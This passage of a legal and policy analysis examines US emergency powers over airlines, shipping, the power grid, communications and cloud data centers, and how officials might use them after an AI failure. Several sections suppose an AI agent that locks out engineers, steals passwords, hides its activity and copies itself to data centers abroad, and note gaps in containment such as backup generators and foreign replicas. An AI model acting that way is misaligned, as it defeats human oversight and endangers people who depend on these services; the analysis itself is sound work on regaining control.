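Since the airlines sign their contracts in peacetime, the military can look for such weaknesses before it needs the planes. Its inspectors examine an airline's aircraft, training, crew qualifications, maintenance and quality control before the airline receives a contract, and the military reviews its performance every six months. The published list of what inspectors examine does not mention scheduling or dispatch software. A future contract could require each airline to keep an up-to-date copy of its crew records outside the main system, and to practice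 flying its pledged aircraft without that system. This would cost the airlines money, but the military has leverage because it gives them business in peacetime.

The military's own AI systems could also fail. In his Senate statement, Reed described AI tools at Transportation Command that range from chatbots to "agentic AI workflows", including models that predict demand for transport and help manage capacity. A bad forecast could send working planes to the wrong place. The command is also building a new transport management system, due for full use by fiscal year 2030. Its developers see opportunities to cut manual tasks by 95 percent, which might leave fewer people who can do the work by hand.

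### Sealift agreements and the requisition of ships

The Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement is similar to the air fleet program, but for shipping. Companies pledge space on US-flag ships, along with the containers, trucks, rail links and terminals that move cargo to and from them. In return, they get preference for the military's peacetime cargo. The agreement also has three stages. At Stage III, a company must provide at least half of its US-flag capacity, including the full capacity of any ship for which it receives a federal security subsidy. Because it is a voluntary agreement under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, rival companies can plan together.

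The military would depend heavily on these companies in a long war. According to Reed, an activated agreement would provide nearly 20 percent of the capacity for moving dry cargo when forces deploy, and over 95 percent of the ocean capacity for resupplying them with dry cargo afterwards. A parallel agreement covers 18 tankers.

Shipping companies keep their own crews and computer systems when the military uses their ships, so faults in those systems can affect the military here too. In June 2017, malware disabled much of the computer network of Maersk, a Danish shipping company whose American subsidiary takes part in the US sealift programs. The ships could still sail, but the company could not take bookings normally, and some of its port terminals could not process containers. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in roughly ten days. A government with a claim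 on every Maersk ship would still have had to wait for the terminals to recover or find others.

The government has a stronger power over ships. Under section 56301 of Title 46 of the US Code, the Secretary of Transportation may requisition a ship, or the use of one, after the President proclaims a national emergency or that the security of the national defense makes it advisable. The power covers US-registered ships, ships under construction in the country, and ships owned by US citizens, even under foreign flags. The government must pay just compensation.

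A requisition can transfer possession of a ship to the government, unlike an activation under the sealift agreement. Officials could then put their own captain aboard, disconnect the navigation software and have the crew steer by hand. This would work better on a ship than on most infrastructure, because a ship carries its own engines, fuel and controls. Requisition could help the government take back a ship from a failing AI system if the manual controls still worked and people aboard knew how to use them.

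Those people could be hard to find. The statute provides for ships but not for their crews, and Reed warned that government and commercial vessels all draw on the same limited pool of civilian sailors. The government also relied on civilians in 1942, when it requisitioned almost the entire American ocean-going merchant fleet and hired the shipping companies to keep running it, much as it had left railway managers at work after the 1917 takeover. Requisitioning a ship would not restore the booking system on shore, either, so a government might have a working container ship without a reliable list of its cargo.

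### The grounding of 11 September 2001

The sealift and air fleet programs exist to keep transport moving, but the government can also order it to stop. On 11 September 2001, after hijackers crashed two airliners into the World Trade Center and a third into the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration shut down civil aviation nationwide. At about 9:45 a.m., its command center told controllers to have every aircraft land at the nearest suitable airport. About 4,500 planes were in the air. Controllers radioed the order to pilots, the planes landed without an accident, and the skies were almost empty of civil traffic by shortly after noon. Canada took in more than 200 flights bound for the United States.

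The agency could act this quickly because it already had authority over the airspace, and its controllers were in radio contact with nearly every airliner. It did not have to wait for an emergency declaration, which came three days later. The pilots also wanted to obey and had working control of their planes. They could change course, find an unfamiliar airport and land by hand if necessary.

United Airlines Flight 93 was still in the air when the order went out, but the order had no effect on it because hijackers had taken the controls. Passengers fought to retake the plane, and it crashed in Pennsylvania a few minutes after ten. An AI agent that had shut out a plane's pilots or a utility's engineers would put the government in a similar position, because the people who received the order could not carry it out.

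Stopping was also safer for aviation than it would be for many other services, since a parked plane endangers nobody. Restarting was harder because many planes and crews were far from where the schedule needed them when the government began to let airlines fly again on 13 September. The airlines relied on their scheduling systems to reorganize them. If a failure of those systems had caused the grounding, the airlines would have had to do that work by hand or wait for a repair.

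## Emergency orders to electric utilities

Utilities, power companies and regional grid operators run the American power grid, and no federal agency directs it the way the Federal Aviation Administration directs air traffic. The states mostly decide which power plants open and close. In an emergency, however, three sections of the Federal Power Act let the federal government step in. Section 202(c) lets the Secretary of Energy order companies to generate and deliver electricity. Section 215A lets the Secretary order a wider range of measures once the President has identified a grid security emergency. Section 16 lets the President take possession of a federally licensed hydroelectric project.

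### The three powers

| | Section 202(c) | Section 215A | Section 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War, or an emergency that the Energy Secretary finds | A grid security emergency that the President identifies in writing | The President's written opinion that national safety demands it |
| Who must obey | The text names nobody; in practice, plant owners and grid operators | Owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure, and the bodies that oversee reliability standards | Holders of federal hydroelectric licenses |
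| Duration | 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental law; otherwise no fixed limit | 15 days, renewable each time the President makes a new finding | As long as the President thinks necessary |
| Who pays | The companies agree, or regulators set the terms; customers usually pay in the end | Customers, if the company cannot otherwise recover large costs; defense facilities pay for measures that protect their own supply | The federal government |
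| Past use | 21 orders from 1977 to 2024, and 61 in the last two years | Apparently none | No well-known case |

The U.S. Congress enacted section 202(c) in 1935. It applies during a war, or when the Secretary of Energy finds an emergency resulting from a jump in demand, from a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, "or other causes". The Secretary may then order whatever temporary connections, generation and delivery he thinks will best meet the emergency. He can act within hours because he doesn't have to give notice or hold a hearing. The statute still refers to a commission, but the power moved to the Secretary when the Energy Department was created in 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In its view, the Secretary can require almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates.

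A company is not liable for breaking an environmental law when obeying a section 202(c) order requires it, even if a court later strikes the order down. This protection matters because the plants ordered to run are often old and polluting.

Congress added section 215A in 2015. The Energy Department's rule for its use, in the Federal Register (2018), describes it as a supplement to section 202(c). Section 215A covers "critical electric infrastructure", which means parts of the high-voltage network whose loss would harm national security, the economy or public health and safety. The Secretary may order any emergency measures he considers necessary to protect or restore the network's reliability. He must first consult the industry, other agencies and the Canadian and Mexican authorities, but only as far as the urgency allows.

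Section 215A also covers any electrical equipment that serves a military facility on the Secretary's list of sites critical to defense and vulnerable to losing outside power. If the air base in the earlier example were on that list, the Secretary could issue orders about the local substation that feeds it, and the base would pay the full extra cost. No president appears to have identified a grid security emergency, so nobody has used these procedures in a real one.

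Section 16 dates from 1920, when factories needed large amounts of electricity to make nitrates for explosives. It allows the President to take over a licensed project in order to make munitions or "for any other purpose involving the safety of the United States". This is a form of seizure because the government takes "possession, management, and control", whereas the other two sections leave the owner's staff operating the equipment. The government must pay compensation based on a reasonable peacetime profit, and must also cover the cost of returning the property in good condition.

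This old power could be useful after an AI failure. Many hydroelectric stations can start without outside electricity, so they are good places to begin restarting a grid after a blackout. The government also employs people who know how to run one, because the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation operate large dams. They would have to learn the particular station, and its manual controls would have to work. But hydroelectric stations produce only about 6 percent of American electricity, and the government already owns many of the largest, so section 16 could directly restore only a small part of the supply.

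### Coal plants past their closing dates

For decades the Energy Department rarely used section 202(c). The order counts in the table above come from National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, which describes the 21 earlier orders as responses to short crises such as hurricanes and extreme heat. Many of the recent orders instead stop old power plants from closing.

The first of these concerned J.H. Campbell, a large coal plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on 31 May 2025, with the approval of state regulators and MISO, the regional grid operator. On 23 May, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the company and MISO to keep the plant available for 90 days. The 90-day limit has made little practical difference. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39*, from August 2026, lists five earlier orders for Campbell that ran one after another. A seventh order,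 issued in November, runs until 12 February 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*.

The department has issued similar orders for six other plants. Mondaq's *DOE Orders On Availability Of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged In Court* lists two in Indiana and one each in Colorado and Washington. Howland (2026), in *DOE orders OUC’s 465-MW coal unit in Florida to continue running*, reported that the department justified an order for a coal unit near Orlando partly by the needs of data centers that might be built in Florida, although the state was at "normal risk" of long-term shortages.

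Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million keeping the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open under these orders (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). The company asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for a way to recover its costs, and FERC spread them over an 11-state region (FERC, 2025, *Order on Complaint*).

The benefits to customers are harder to determine. Wright says that keeping plants like Campbell available has prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. Environmental groups reply that there is no evidence Campbell was ever needed to avoid a grid emergency. Howland's (2026) review, *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?*, found that some of the units ran when the grid was under strain and may have contributed to reliability. This is weak evidence that they prevented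 blackouts, since other plants might have supplied the power instead.

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit vacated it on 11 September 2026. The court held in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that the department may use section 202(c) only if a shortage of electricity threatens serious harm and the federal government has to step in at once because the states cannot or will not. The department had shown only that a shortage was possible, and one of the reports it relied on had found that MISO had adequate resources for the expected summer peak.

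The court said that an emergency could exist years before a blackout. Its example was a deteriorating nuclear plant that risks a serious outage in three years unless someone acts now. The plant's condition could be an emergency today if the department had reason to believe that the state could not or would not act in time.

The department has asked the full court to rehear the case. A coalition of states led by West Virginia supports the request (Lotshaw, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*), and Michigan opposes it (Mehta, 2026, *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*). The court had not announced a decision by mid-November, when the department issued the seventh order.

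The court vacated only the first order, which had expired in August 2025, so CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* slightly overstates the legal position when it describes the seventh order as defiance of the court. The seventh order is new and cites new evidence from last winter's cold weather. But it also relies on the conditions behind the original order, and it could well fail if a court applied the same test.

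### Whether an AI accident would qualify

Suppose the AI system that balances supply and demand at the base's utility shuts down several power stations by mistake. Nobody has attacked it, and the engineers can't yet explain what it did.

Section 215A might not apply, because the U.S. Code defines a grid security emergency by its cause. The cause must be a solar storm, a direct physical attack, or a malicious act that uses electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that can disable electronics). It must also have significantly harmed the grid's reliability, or be about to.

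On a narrow reading, this excludes the utility's accident. A malicious act normally requires intent to harm, and a program that misjudges demand has none. Congress also clearly considered causes without malice, since it included solar storms, but it did not include equipment faults or software errors. Section 215A also lacks any phrase like "or other causes", which appears in section 202(c) of the same Act.

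The text could be read more broadly, because it does not specify who must commit the malicious act. An AI agent that steals passwords, locks out the engineers and hides its activity behaves much as a hacker would and does the same damage. The President also makes the finding himself, and he may have to make it when nobody can tell a fault from an intrusion. Since the definition includes "imminent danger", he need not wait for the damage.

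The narrow reading seems right for an ordinary malfunction. The broader reading is more plausible for an agent that works against its operator, although a court might hesitate to find that software acted with malice. If a person had told the agent to attack the grid, or tampered with it to make it do so, section 215A would easily apply.

In the first days, a president who reasonably suspected hackers could probably identify a grid security emergency in good faith, and the Secretary's orders could then last for 15 days. If investigators traced the trouble to a software error, the President might still try to renew the orders, because the section allows renewal when a measure "continues to be required". A utility that objected would argue that there had never been a grid security emergency.

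Section 202(c) would be the safer choice for responding to an accident, because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026) notes that the department's rule defines an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy", which may result from an unexpected outage or breakdown of facilities. Several power stations stopping without warning would meet that definition, whatever the cause.

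The Michigan ruling would probably not prevent such an order. The court described section 202(c) as a last resort for when states, utilities and grid operators are unable or unwilling to respond, and a utility whose AI system has locked out its engineers is unable to respond. The Secretary would have more trouble justifying an order if the system were behaving strangely but customers still had electricity. He would need specific evidence of how serious a shortage was likely to be, and when and where it would happen. He would also have to explain why the state could not deal with it.

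Section 202(c) has a wider trigger than section 215A but seems to authorize a narrower range of orders. It lets the Secretary require companies to connect equipment and to produce and move electricity, but it does not mention software. He could order a power station to produce a fixed amount, and its staff might comply by switching to manual control. His authority to order the AI system itself disconnected would be less clear. Section 215A would support that order much more clearly, because disconnecting a dangerous controller is an obvious "emergency measure". After an accidental failure, the Secretary might therefore lack clear authority for the order he most wanted to give. The August 2026 executive order on the bulk-power system would help only if the equipment came from certain foreign suppliers.

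This gap may matter less than it seems, since a utility whose software has just caused a blackout will usually want to disconnect it without being ordered to. An order would be more useful if the utility's managers disagreed with the government about the danger, or hesitated to disconnect a system that was still supplying power to most customers.

Suppose the utility's customers need 1,000 megawatts and the AI system has shut down stations that supplied 400. Under section 202(c), the Secretary could order the owner of an old coal plant to produce 150 megawatts, although the plant might take most of a day to start from cold. He could also order a neighboring utility to connect and send another 150. The utility would then be short by 100 megawatts instead of 400. In August 2020, as Hurricane Laura approached, the utility that serves Houston asked for an order authorizing this kind of temporary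 connection so that it could help restore power.

But the Secretary could supply replacement power without giving the engineers back control of their grid, and the base might still be dark. If the AI system keeps opening the switches at the base's substation, extra electricity elsewhere on the network will not reach the base until someone goes there and works the switches by hand, as Ukrainian crews did after a cyberattack in 2015. The neighboring utility might also have good reason to object to the connection, because disturbances could spread from a network with a faulty controller.

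### Cutting electricity to data centers

The missing 100 megawatts could also come from reducing demand, since a single large data center can use that much. Texas enacted a law for this purpose, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. It applies mainly to sites that use at least 75 megawatts. Those that connect to the grid after 2025 must generally allow their utility to cut them off when ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, has to impose blackouts to keep the system from collapsing. In an emergency, ERCOT can also require large users with backup generators to either run them or reduce their consumption, with reasonable notice. Some critical facilities are exempt.

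The law has a size threshold because it is meant to protect the grid from a shortage. The cloud company's failed data center has 10,000 servers. If these are ordinary machines, the data center might use only about 10 megawatts, and the law would probably not cover it. If they are the much larger servers that companies use to train AI models, it could use 100 megawatts or more.

The federal government has done something similar under section 202(c). On 25 January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, the Energy Department ordered ERCOT to make data centers and other large users run their backup generators once ERCOT had used its own resources, or if the grid reached the highest level of emergency. The order lasted only two days, and FOX 4's *Texas winter storm* (2026) reported that it exempted hospitals, defense sites, air traffic control, emergency call centers and water treatment plants, among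 others.

The department has since used the idea elsewhere. It told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators during a July heat wave, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026). In October, a new order let a distributor direct large customers to switch to backup power if necessary, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026).

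Grid operators also have their own authority to order utilities to cut off customers to save the wider system. Utilities usually do this by switching off whole areas in turn. But in January 2026 PJM, the country's largest grid operator, said it planned a change under which new large users that did not bring their own generation could lose power before other customers.

### What backup generators change

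A data center normally keeps running when it loses grid power. Batteries power the servers for a few minutes while diesel generators start, usually automatically. Without fuel deliveries, the generators can often run for a day or two. Some newer data centers have gas turbines on site and depend on the grid much less.

Running a data center on backup power is convenient if the government wants to free electricity for homes and hospitals, because the data center keeps serving its customers while others use its share of the grid. Wright has said the country has 35 gigawatts of backup generation that it could use this way. Mint's *Trump administration taps data centres for backup power ahead of snowstorm* was more cautious, because it was unclear whether the plan would work at short notice, and extra generation doesn't help people whose local lines are down.

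Utilities also have to manage the switch carefully. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to move to their backup systems almost at once. This left the grid with about 1,500 megawatts more than it needed, and its operators had to bring the voltage back down. A shock of that size could be much harder to absorb if the grid's control software had already failed.

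If the government ordered the grid supply to the cloud company's failed data center cut to stop an AI agent, backup generators would keep the agent running on diesel. Officials would also have to shut down the generators, or stop fuel deliveries and wait for the diesel to run out. Section 202(c) is a poor basis for this because it lets the Secretary require generation but does not mention forbidding it. Its conditions for an emergency order also may not be met, since an agent that has taken over a data center has not necessarily caused an electricity shortage. Several proposed laws on AI shutdown would deal with the computers directly.

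Section 215A may apply to some data centers because it covers "users" of critical electric infrastructure as well as utilities. A data center that draws power directly from the high-voltage network is plausibly a user. If an AI agent inside it were attacking the grid, and the President accepted that the attack was malicious, the Secretary could arguably order the owner to disconnect the site and switch off its generators. The Secretary could not do so merely because the agent was copying itself to other customers' servers, however dangerous that was, since the grid's reliability would not be at risk.

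## Presidential war powers over communications, and whether they reach the cloud

An AI agent that spreads between a cloud company's servers may never affect the power grid, so the Federal Power Act gives the government little authority over it. But the agent needs a network to spread, and presidents have held emergency powers over communications networks since the age of radio. The main ones are in section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606).

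### What section 706 allows

Section 706 contains three main powers, each with its own trigger. The table follows the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 47*.

| Subsection | Trigger | What it covers | What the President may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | A war in which the United States is engaged | Messages sent through carriers, such as telephone companies | Give priority to messages he considers essential to national defense |
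| (c) | A proclamation of war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | Radio stations, and devices that could guide navigation from more than five miles away | Suspend or amend federal rules, close stations and remove equipment, or let a department use or control them |
| (d) | A proclamation of war or threat of war involving the United States | Facilities and stations for wire communication | The same as under (c) |

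A national emergency with no threat of war therefore gives the President power over radio stations but not over cables. This limit matters in an AI failure because data centers connect to the outside world mainly by fiber-optic cable. A malfunction at a cloud company is not a war, though the President could act on a reasonable suspicion of a foreign attack, as in a grid security emergency. His justification would weaken once investigators found an ordinary fault.

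The priority power in subsection (a) resembles a rated order. A carrier that obeys is not liable for putting the government's messages first. The government also runs milder priority programs in peacetime. Under one, Telecommunications Service Priority, carriers install and repair lines for enrolled hospitals, utilities and military bases before other customers' lines. The program could help engineers coordinate a repair.

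Subsection (b) makes it a crime to obstruct communications by physical force during a war, and lets the President use the armed forces to prevent such obstruction. An AI agent that jams a network with its own traffic uses no physical force, so the subsection would rarely apply.

Section 706 does not define war. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the legislative history does not settle the meaning either. In a 1929 hearing, Senator Clarence Dill said that the President had complete power in wartime but that his power in peacetime was unclear. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) defines a "wartime emergency" under section 706 as a crisis that permits the President to use his war powers under that section.

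The wire power ends six months after the war or threat of war ends. Congress may end it sooner by a concurrent resolution, which the President does not sign. But a 1983 Supreme Court decision against such legislative vetoes probably makes that check unenforceable. The radio power has no time limit.

The government must pay owners just compensation for use or control. The President decides the amount and asks Congress to appropriate it. An owner who disagrees receives 75 percent of that amount and may sue for more. If the President valued a month's use of the cloud company's network at $40 million and the company objected, it would receive $30 million. If a court later valued the use at $50 million, the company would receive another $20 million. The U.S. Code provides this payment only for use or control, so the owner of a facility that the President merely closed would have to argue that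 the closure was a taking of property under the Fifth Amendment.

A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000. An individual faces up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years if they intend to injure the United States.

A standing executive order delegates most of these powers to the director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, who could then give the detailed orders once the President has made the necessary proclamations and findings. It is a small policy office, and its director would depend on the FCC, other agencies and the companies for technical knowledge.

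### How Roosevelt used it

The 1934 Act originally gave the President emergency powers over radio but not over wires. Congress had authorized the government to take over the telephone companies in 1918, but through a wartime resolution that had since expired. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) recommended extending the President's emergency powers to wires.

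The committee did not doubt that the large companies would cooperate, but it worried about speed. There were several thousand independent telephone companies, and businesses outside the industry owned thousands of miles of wire for their own use. In an emergency, the Army or Navy might need a particular line before anyone could negotiate a contract for it. The committee added that no agency planned to take over communications systems in general.

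Congress passed the amendment in January 1942. *Executive Order 9089* (Roosevelt, 1942) then gave the new power to a board of five officials from the FCC, the Army, the Navy, the State Department and the Treasury. The board could let a department use, supervise or close particular lines or whole types of line, but only when this was essential to national security and the successful conduct of the war. It also had to disrupt industry as little as possible. Unless the board decided otherwise, the companies' managers and employees were to carry on "in the usual and ordinary course of business".

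A December 1941 order had already given the board power over radio stations and message priority. President Truman abolished the board in 1947. During the Korean War, his *Executive Order 10312* used the radio power again, calling for plans to silence or control radio stations so that enemy bombers could not navigate by their signals. The order relied on the national emergency he had proclaimed a year earlier.

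JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary by the telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce, therefore wrongly states that no president has ever invoked section 706. But the wartime record provides little evidence about whether a government could run a network without its operators' help, because Roosevelt's order relied on the companies' own staff, who knew their equipment and wanted to win the war.

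### Whether it covers the internet

The argument that section 706 contains an internet "kill switch" became prominent in 2010, when Congress was considering a bill on cyber emergencies. The bill, which failed, would have let the President take control of critical networks for 30 days, with extensions up to 120. When critics said this was too much power, the bill's sponsors replied that the President already had more. Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* quotes a Senate committee's statement that section 706 let the President take over wire communications and "shut a network down". A Department of Homeland Security official had also told Congress that the section covered presidential emergency powers.

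The textual argument for this view is strongest under subsection (d). The Communications Act defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds of all kinds by wire, cable or a similar connection, and it includes the facilities and services incidental to that transmission. Fiber-optic cables that carry internet traffic easily fit this definition, as does the equipment that routes it.

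David Opderbeck, a law professor, doubts the Senate committee's conclusion, which he calls a dramatic and unprecedented claim of authority over the internet. He points out in *Cybersecurity and Executive Power* that the phrase "devices capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" in subsection (c), read literally, would cover anything that runs on electricity. He thinks it refers to broadcasting equipment that the government already regulates.

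Laura West, a military lawyer, goes further in *Building Cyber Walls* (2021) and argues that Congress effectively excluded the internet. She traces the words of subsection (c) through the hearings. In 1934 Congress left out the word "systems" because the word seemed to let the President close entire telephone and radio networks. In 1951 the Defense Department asked for power over "devices" as well, to stop enemy aircraft and missiles from homing in on their signals. A manufacturers' representative warned that the draft could cover electric razors and oil heaters. In response, Congress limited the power to devices "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

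This history is good evidence that subsection (c) does not cover laptops, telephones or servers. It is weaker evidence about mobile networks, because a cell tower is probably a "station for radio communication" and the five-mile limit seems to apply only to devices. West leaves open whether the power covers cell towers and satellites. A president could probably take mobile networks off the air in any national emergency, but in an AI failure this would also cut off any engineers using their phones to fix it.

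The history also provides little information about subsection (d), which West mostly sets aside because few cyberattacks amount to a threat of war. She argues that the internet is closer to "electronic communication" than to wire communication, but that distinction comes largely from later privacy law, and the 1934 Act has its own definition of wire communication.

West's other main argument is that the President has no internet rules left to suspend or amend, because in 2018 the FCC classified internet access as an "information service", which it regulates only lightly. The FCC reversed the classification in 2024, but a federal appeals court rejected the change in January 2025, so the lighter treatment still applies. The argument is strong against the power to change rules, especially since section 706 forbids the President to make any change that the FCC could not make itself. It is weaker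 against the powers to close or control a facility, because neither depends on there being a rule to change.

Courts would also consider the effect on speech. West expects them to review any shutdown closely because it would stop millions of people from receiving information, and the tariff decision gives them another reason for caution. They might be more sympathetic to an order that disconnected one dangerous building for two days.

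On what seems to be the better reading, subsection (d) covers internet cables and routing equipment during a war or threat of war, subsection (c) covers radio links in any national emergency, and neither clearly covers the computers they connect. The Senate committee that said the President could shut down a network also said it was "not clear" that he could order something milder, such as blocking a particular piece of malicious code or making a power company protect its own network. Officials responding to an AI failure would usually want the milder kind of measure.

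### The risk of abuse

Several critics worry more about who might use section 706 than about whether it would work. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under President Obama, warned in 2020 that a president could claim a national security threat and use the section to shut down internet traffic. JURIST's commentary adds that a president could merely threaten to close mobile companies unless they stopped carrying news he disliked.

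The priority power could have a similar effect. Matthew Conaty, a former FCC official, examined it in a 2025 paper. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications* reports his concern that a president might favor some traffic so heavily that particular social networks or news sites became slow or hard to reach. Carriers would have no clear way to challenge such an order, and courts tend to defer to presidents on national security. Conaty recommends defining "war" and "national emergency", setting time limits, and giving courts and Congress a role.

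One obstacle to this use of the priority power may be larger than the concern implies. Subsection (a) applies only to carriers that the Act regulates, and a company that provides internet access as an information service may not count as a carrier for that traffic. Large telephone companies provide both regulated carrier service and internet access, so a dispute over one of their networks could be complicated.

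The government has at least prepared to use section 706. Officials keep a set of secret draft orders, called presidential emergency action documents, ready for a president to sign in a crisis. No complete draft has become public, but records the Brennan Center obtained from George W. Bush's presidential library show that at least one was designed to put section 706 into effect.

In 2020 Representatives Anna Eshoo and Morgan Griffith introduced the Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act, which Congress did not pass. It would have required the President to notify Congress of a shutdown, ended the shutdown unless Congress voted to continue it, and compensated those who lost money. The bill would still have allowed a quick disconnection in an AI emergency, since the vote would have come afterward. Compensation might have made disconnection easier, because a company that expected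 payment would have had less reason to resist.

West prefers a different reform, a national quarantine program that would let the government isolate infected computers and networks. This would work better against an AI agent than a power to shut down the internet, as long as officials could tell which computers the agent had reached.

### A data center under section 706

The cloud company in the earlier example has lost control of a data center with 10,000 servers, where an AI agent is running and trying to spread. Suppose the President suspects that a foreign government is involved and has proclaimed a threat of war, so subsection (d) applies.

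Some equipment in a data center plainly exists for communication, such as the cables that enter the building and the routers that pass traffic between them and the servers. Some cloud companies also own long-distance cables between their sites. Subsection (d) covers any facility for wire communication, so the owner need not be a telephone company, and the 1941 House committee specifically had in mind wires that belonged to other businesses.

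The servers are harder to classify. A server that forwards email is arguably part of a message delivery service. A server that works out an airline's crew schedule mostly uses the network as an office uses a telephone line. If sending results over a cable were enough to make it a communications facility, almost every office in the country would be one too. The data center is therefore best described as a communications facility attached to a large customer, and whether the war powers cover it depends on what the President wants to order.

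An order to close the network links has the clearest legal basis. The company and its carriers would shut off every network cable into the building, so the agent could no longer use them to reach other sites. The order would have to cover the private cables to the company's two healthy data centers as well as the public internet, because the agent could escape through a single open link. It would also have to cover any radio or satellite link, which falls under subsection (c).

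Disconnection would contain the agent without stopping it, and would cut off any customers whose programs still worked. It might also shut out the people trying to make repairs. In October 2021, a mistaken command during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another and from the internet. Engineers could not use their normal remote tools and had to go to the sites, where security measures slowed them further. Facebook was offline for about six hours, even though nobody was working against its staff.

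*Closing the building.* An order to shut the whole data center would be more useful if it covered the servers' electricity and backup generators, because the agent would then stop running there. But the government would have to persuade a court that all 10,000 servers belonged to a facility for wire communication. Its best argument would be that the statute lets the President close a "facility", not just the cables in it. The company could reply that closing the communications part would already achieve what Congress intended in 1942. The company's argument would be stronger, although a judge might be reluctant to let a dangerous system be switched back on while considering the case.

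*Using or controlling the servers.* The same objection applies here. Even if the government won and the President gave the Defense Department the legal right to use the data center for the air base's logistics software, the department's staff could not control the servers without administrator passwords, encryption keys and a working version of the software that assigns tasks to servers. The agent might have changed the passwords.

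Government technicians could still remove the disks, install clean software on each server and restore the customers' data from backups. This might work well, but the cloud company's engineers would normally do it faster because they know the equipment and have the installation files. Neither section 706 nor the Defense Production Act requires any particular engineer to help.

### Contracts and court warrants

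Other laws apply to cloud computing more clearly than section 706 does. The government can use a rated order under the Defense Production Act to obtain cloud capacity for the air base. The economic emergency statute behind the August 2026 grid order can also cover cloud services, but only where foreigners have an interest in the transaction or property. President Obama first used that statute against foreign hackers in 2015.

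The government also has rights as a customer. The Defense Department buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under contracts it awarded in December 2022, so it can order capacity from another supplier without emergency powers. Its standard cloud terms require suppliers to report cyber incidents and preserve evidence. They also give the department access to its data, the staff who work on the contract, and the buildings that hold the data, for purposes such as inspection and investigation.

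These terms could get government engineers into the failed data center quickly. They do not entitle the engineers to run it, and they protect only the government's own work, so the hospitals in the example would have to rely on their own contracts. A future government contract could also require the company to keep an independent set of administrator credentials and to practice restoring the base's software on a competitor's servers. The department would have to negotiate these requirements before a failure.

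Court orders have let US agents change what private computers are doing, which section 706 does not clearly allow. An early case involved DNSChanger, malware that redirected people's web traffic through servers that criminals controlled. The government obtained court permission to take over servers in the United States, and clean replacements kept infected computers connected while their owners removed the malware. West writes that the operation took many months and relied on internet providers' voluntary help to reach individual users. She doubts that such a process would be fast enough in an emergency.

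In April 2021, FBI agents went further and altered victims' computers. Hackers had broken into thousands of servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email program, and left small programs called web shells that let them return and issue commands. Microsoft had released a fix in early March, but hundreds of American servers still had web shells weeks later, often because their owners did not know they were there.

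A federal court in Texas gave the FBI a warrant to remove the web shells. Agents connected to each one with the hackers' password, copied it as evidence, and sent a command through it that made the server delete the shell. They did not ask the servers' owners first, although the FBI tried to notify them afterward. The agents did not repair the weakness in Exchange or remove any other malware, so a server could still have been infected when they finished.

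The operation is the strongest American precedent for intervention in a spreading AI failure, because government staff changed private machines without waiting for each owner to act. Since a 2016 change to the federal rules on warrants, one judge can authorize remote searches and seizures across the country if hackers have damaged computers in at least five federal court districts. A judge can approve an urgent warrant within hours, so the process can be faster than it was with DNSChanger.

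An AI agent would be harder to remove than the web shells, which stayed where the hackers had put them and deleted themselves on command. The FBI knew the password and could test the command beforehand. An agent might have no backdoor for investigators to use, and might copy itself again while they were removing it. They would have to find a weakness in the agent or use each computer's normal controls, which would be easier with the owner's help.

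The law could also be an obstacle, because the 2016 rule requires an investigation into criminal damage to computers, and those crimes are defined by what a person does. If someone had released the agent deliberately, investigators could seek a warrant. If it had started spreading because of an unnoticed training error, they might struggle to identify a crime. But they would not need to name a suspect, and in the first hours they might reasonably suspect a hacker. An Australian statute allows the government to intervene in some serious cyber incidents without a criminal warrant.

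The cloud company could avoid much of this difficulty by inviting the FBI or a security firm to work on its own servers. A warrant would matter more once the agent had reached thousands of computers belonging to small businesses that did not know it was there.

### Copies in other regions and countries

Cloud companies usually keep important data in several buildings so that a fire or power cut in one does not interrupt the service. Customers can also pay for copies in other regions or countries. The copies that make it easier to restore a service also make it harder to stop an AI agent.

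If a usable copy existed elsewhere, the air base would need only a priority order for healthy servers, not government power over the failed data center. But the copy must come from before the failure. Many systems send every change to their other sites within seconds, including mistaken or malicious changes, so all the copies can become corrupt together. The base would need older backups that the AI system could not alter.

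Closing one data center is seldom enough to contain an agent that has copies elsewhere. Suppose the agent is running in six data centers, four in the United States, one in Ireland and one in Singapore. Even a generous reading of section 706 would let the President close only the four American sites. The agent would keep running abroad and could return to the American sites when they reconnected. Disconnecting the country's international cables would separate the American sites from the foreign ones, but it would do enormous damage to everyone else, and the agent could still spread within each group.

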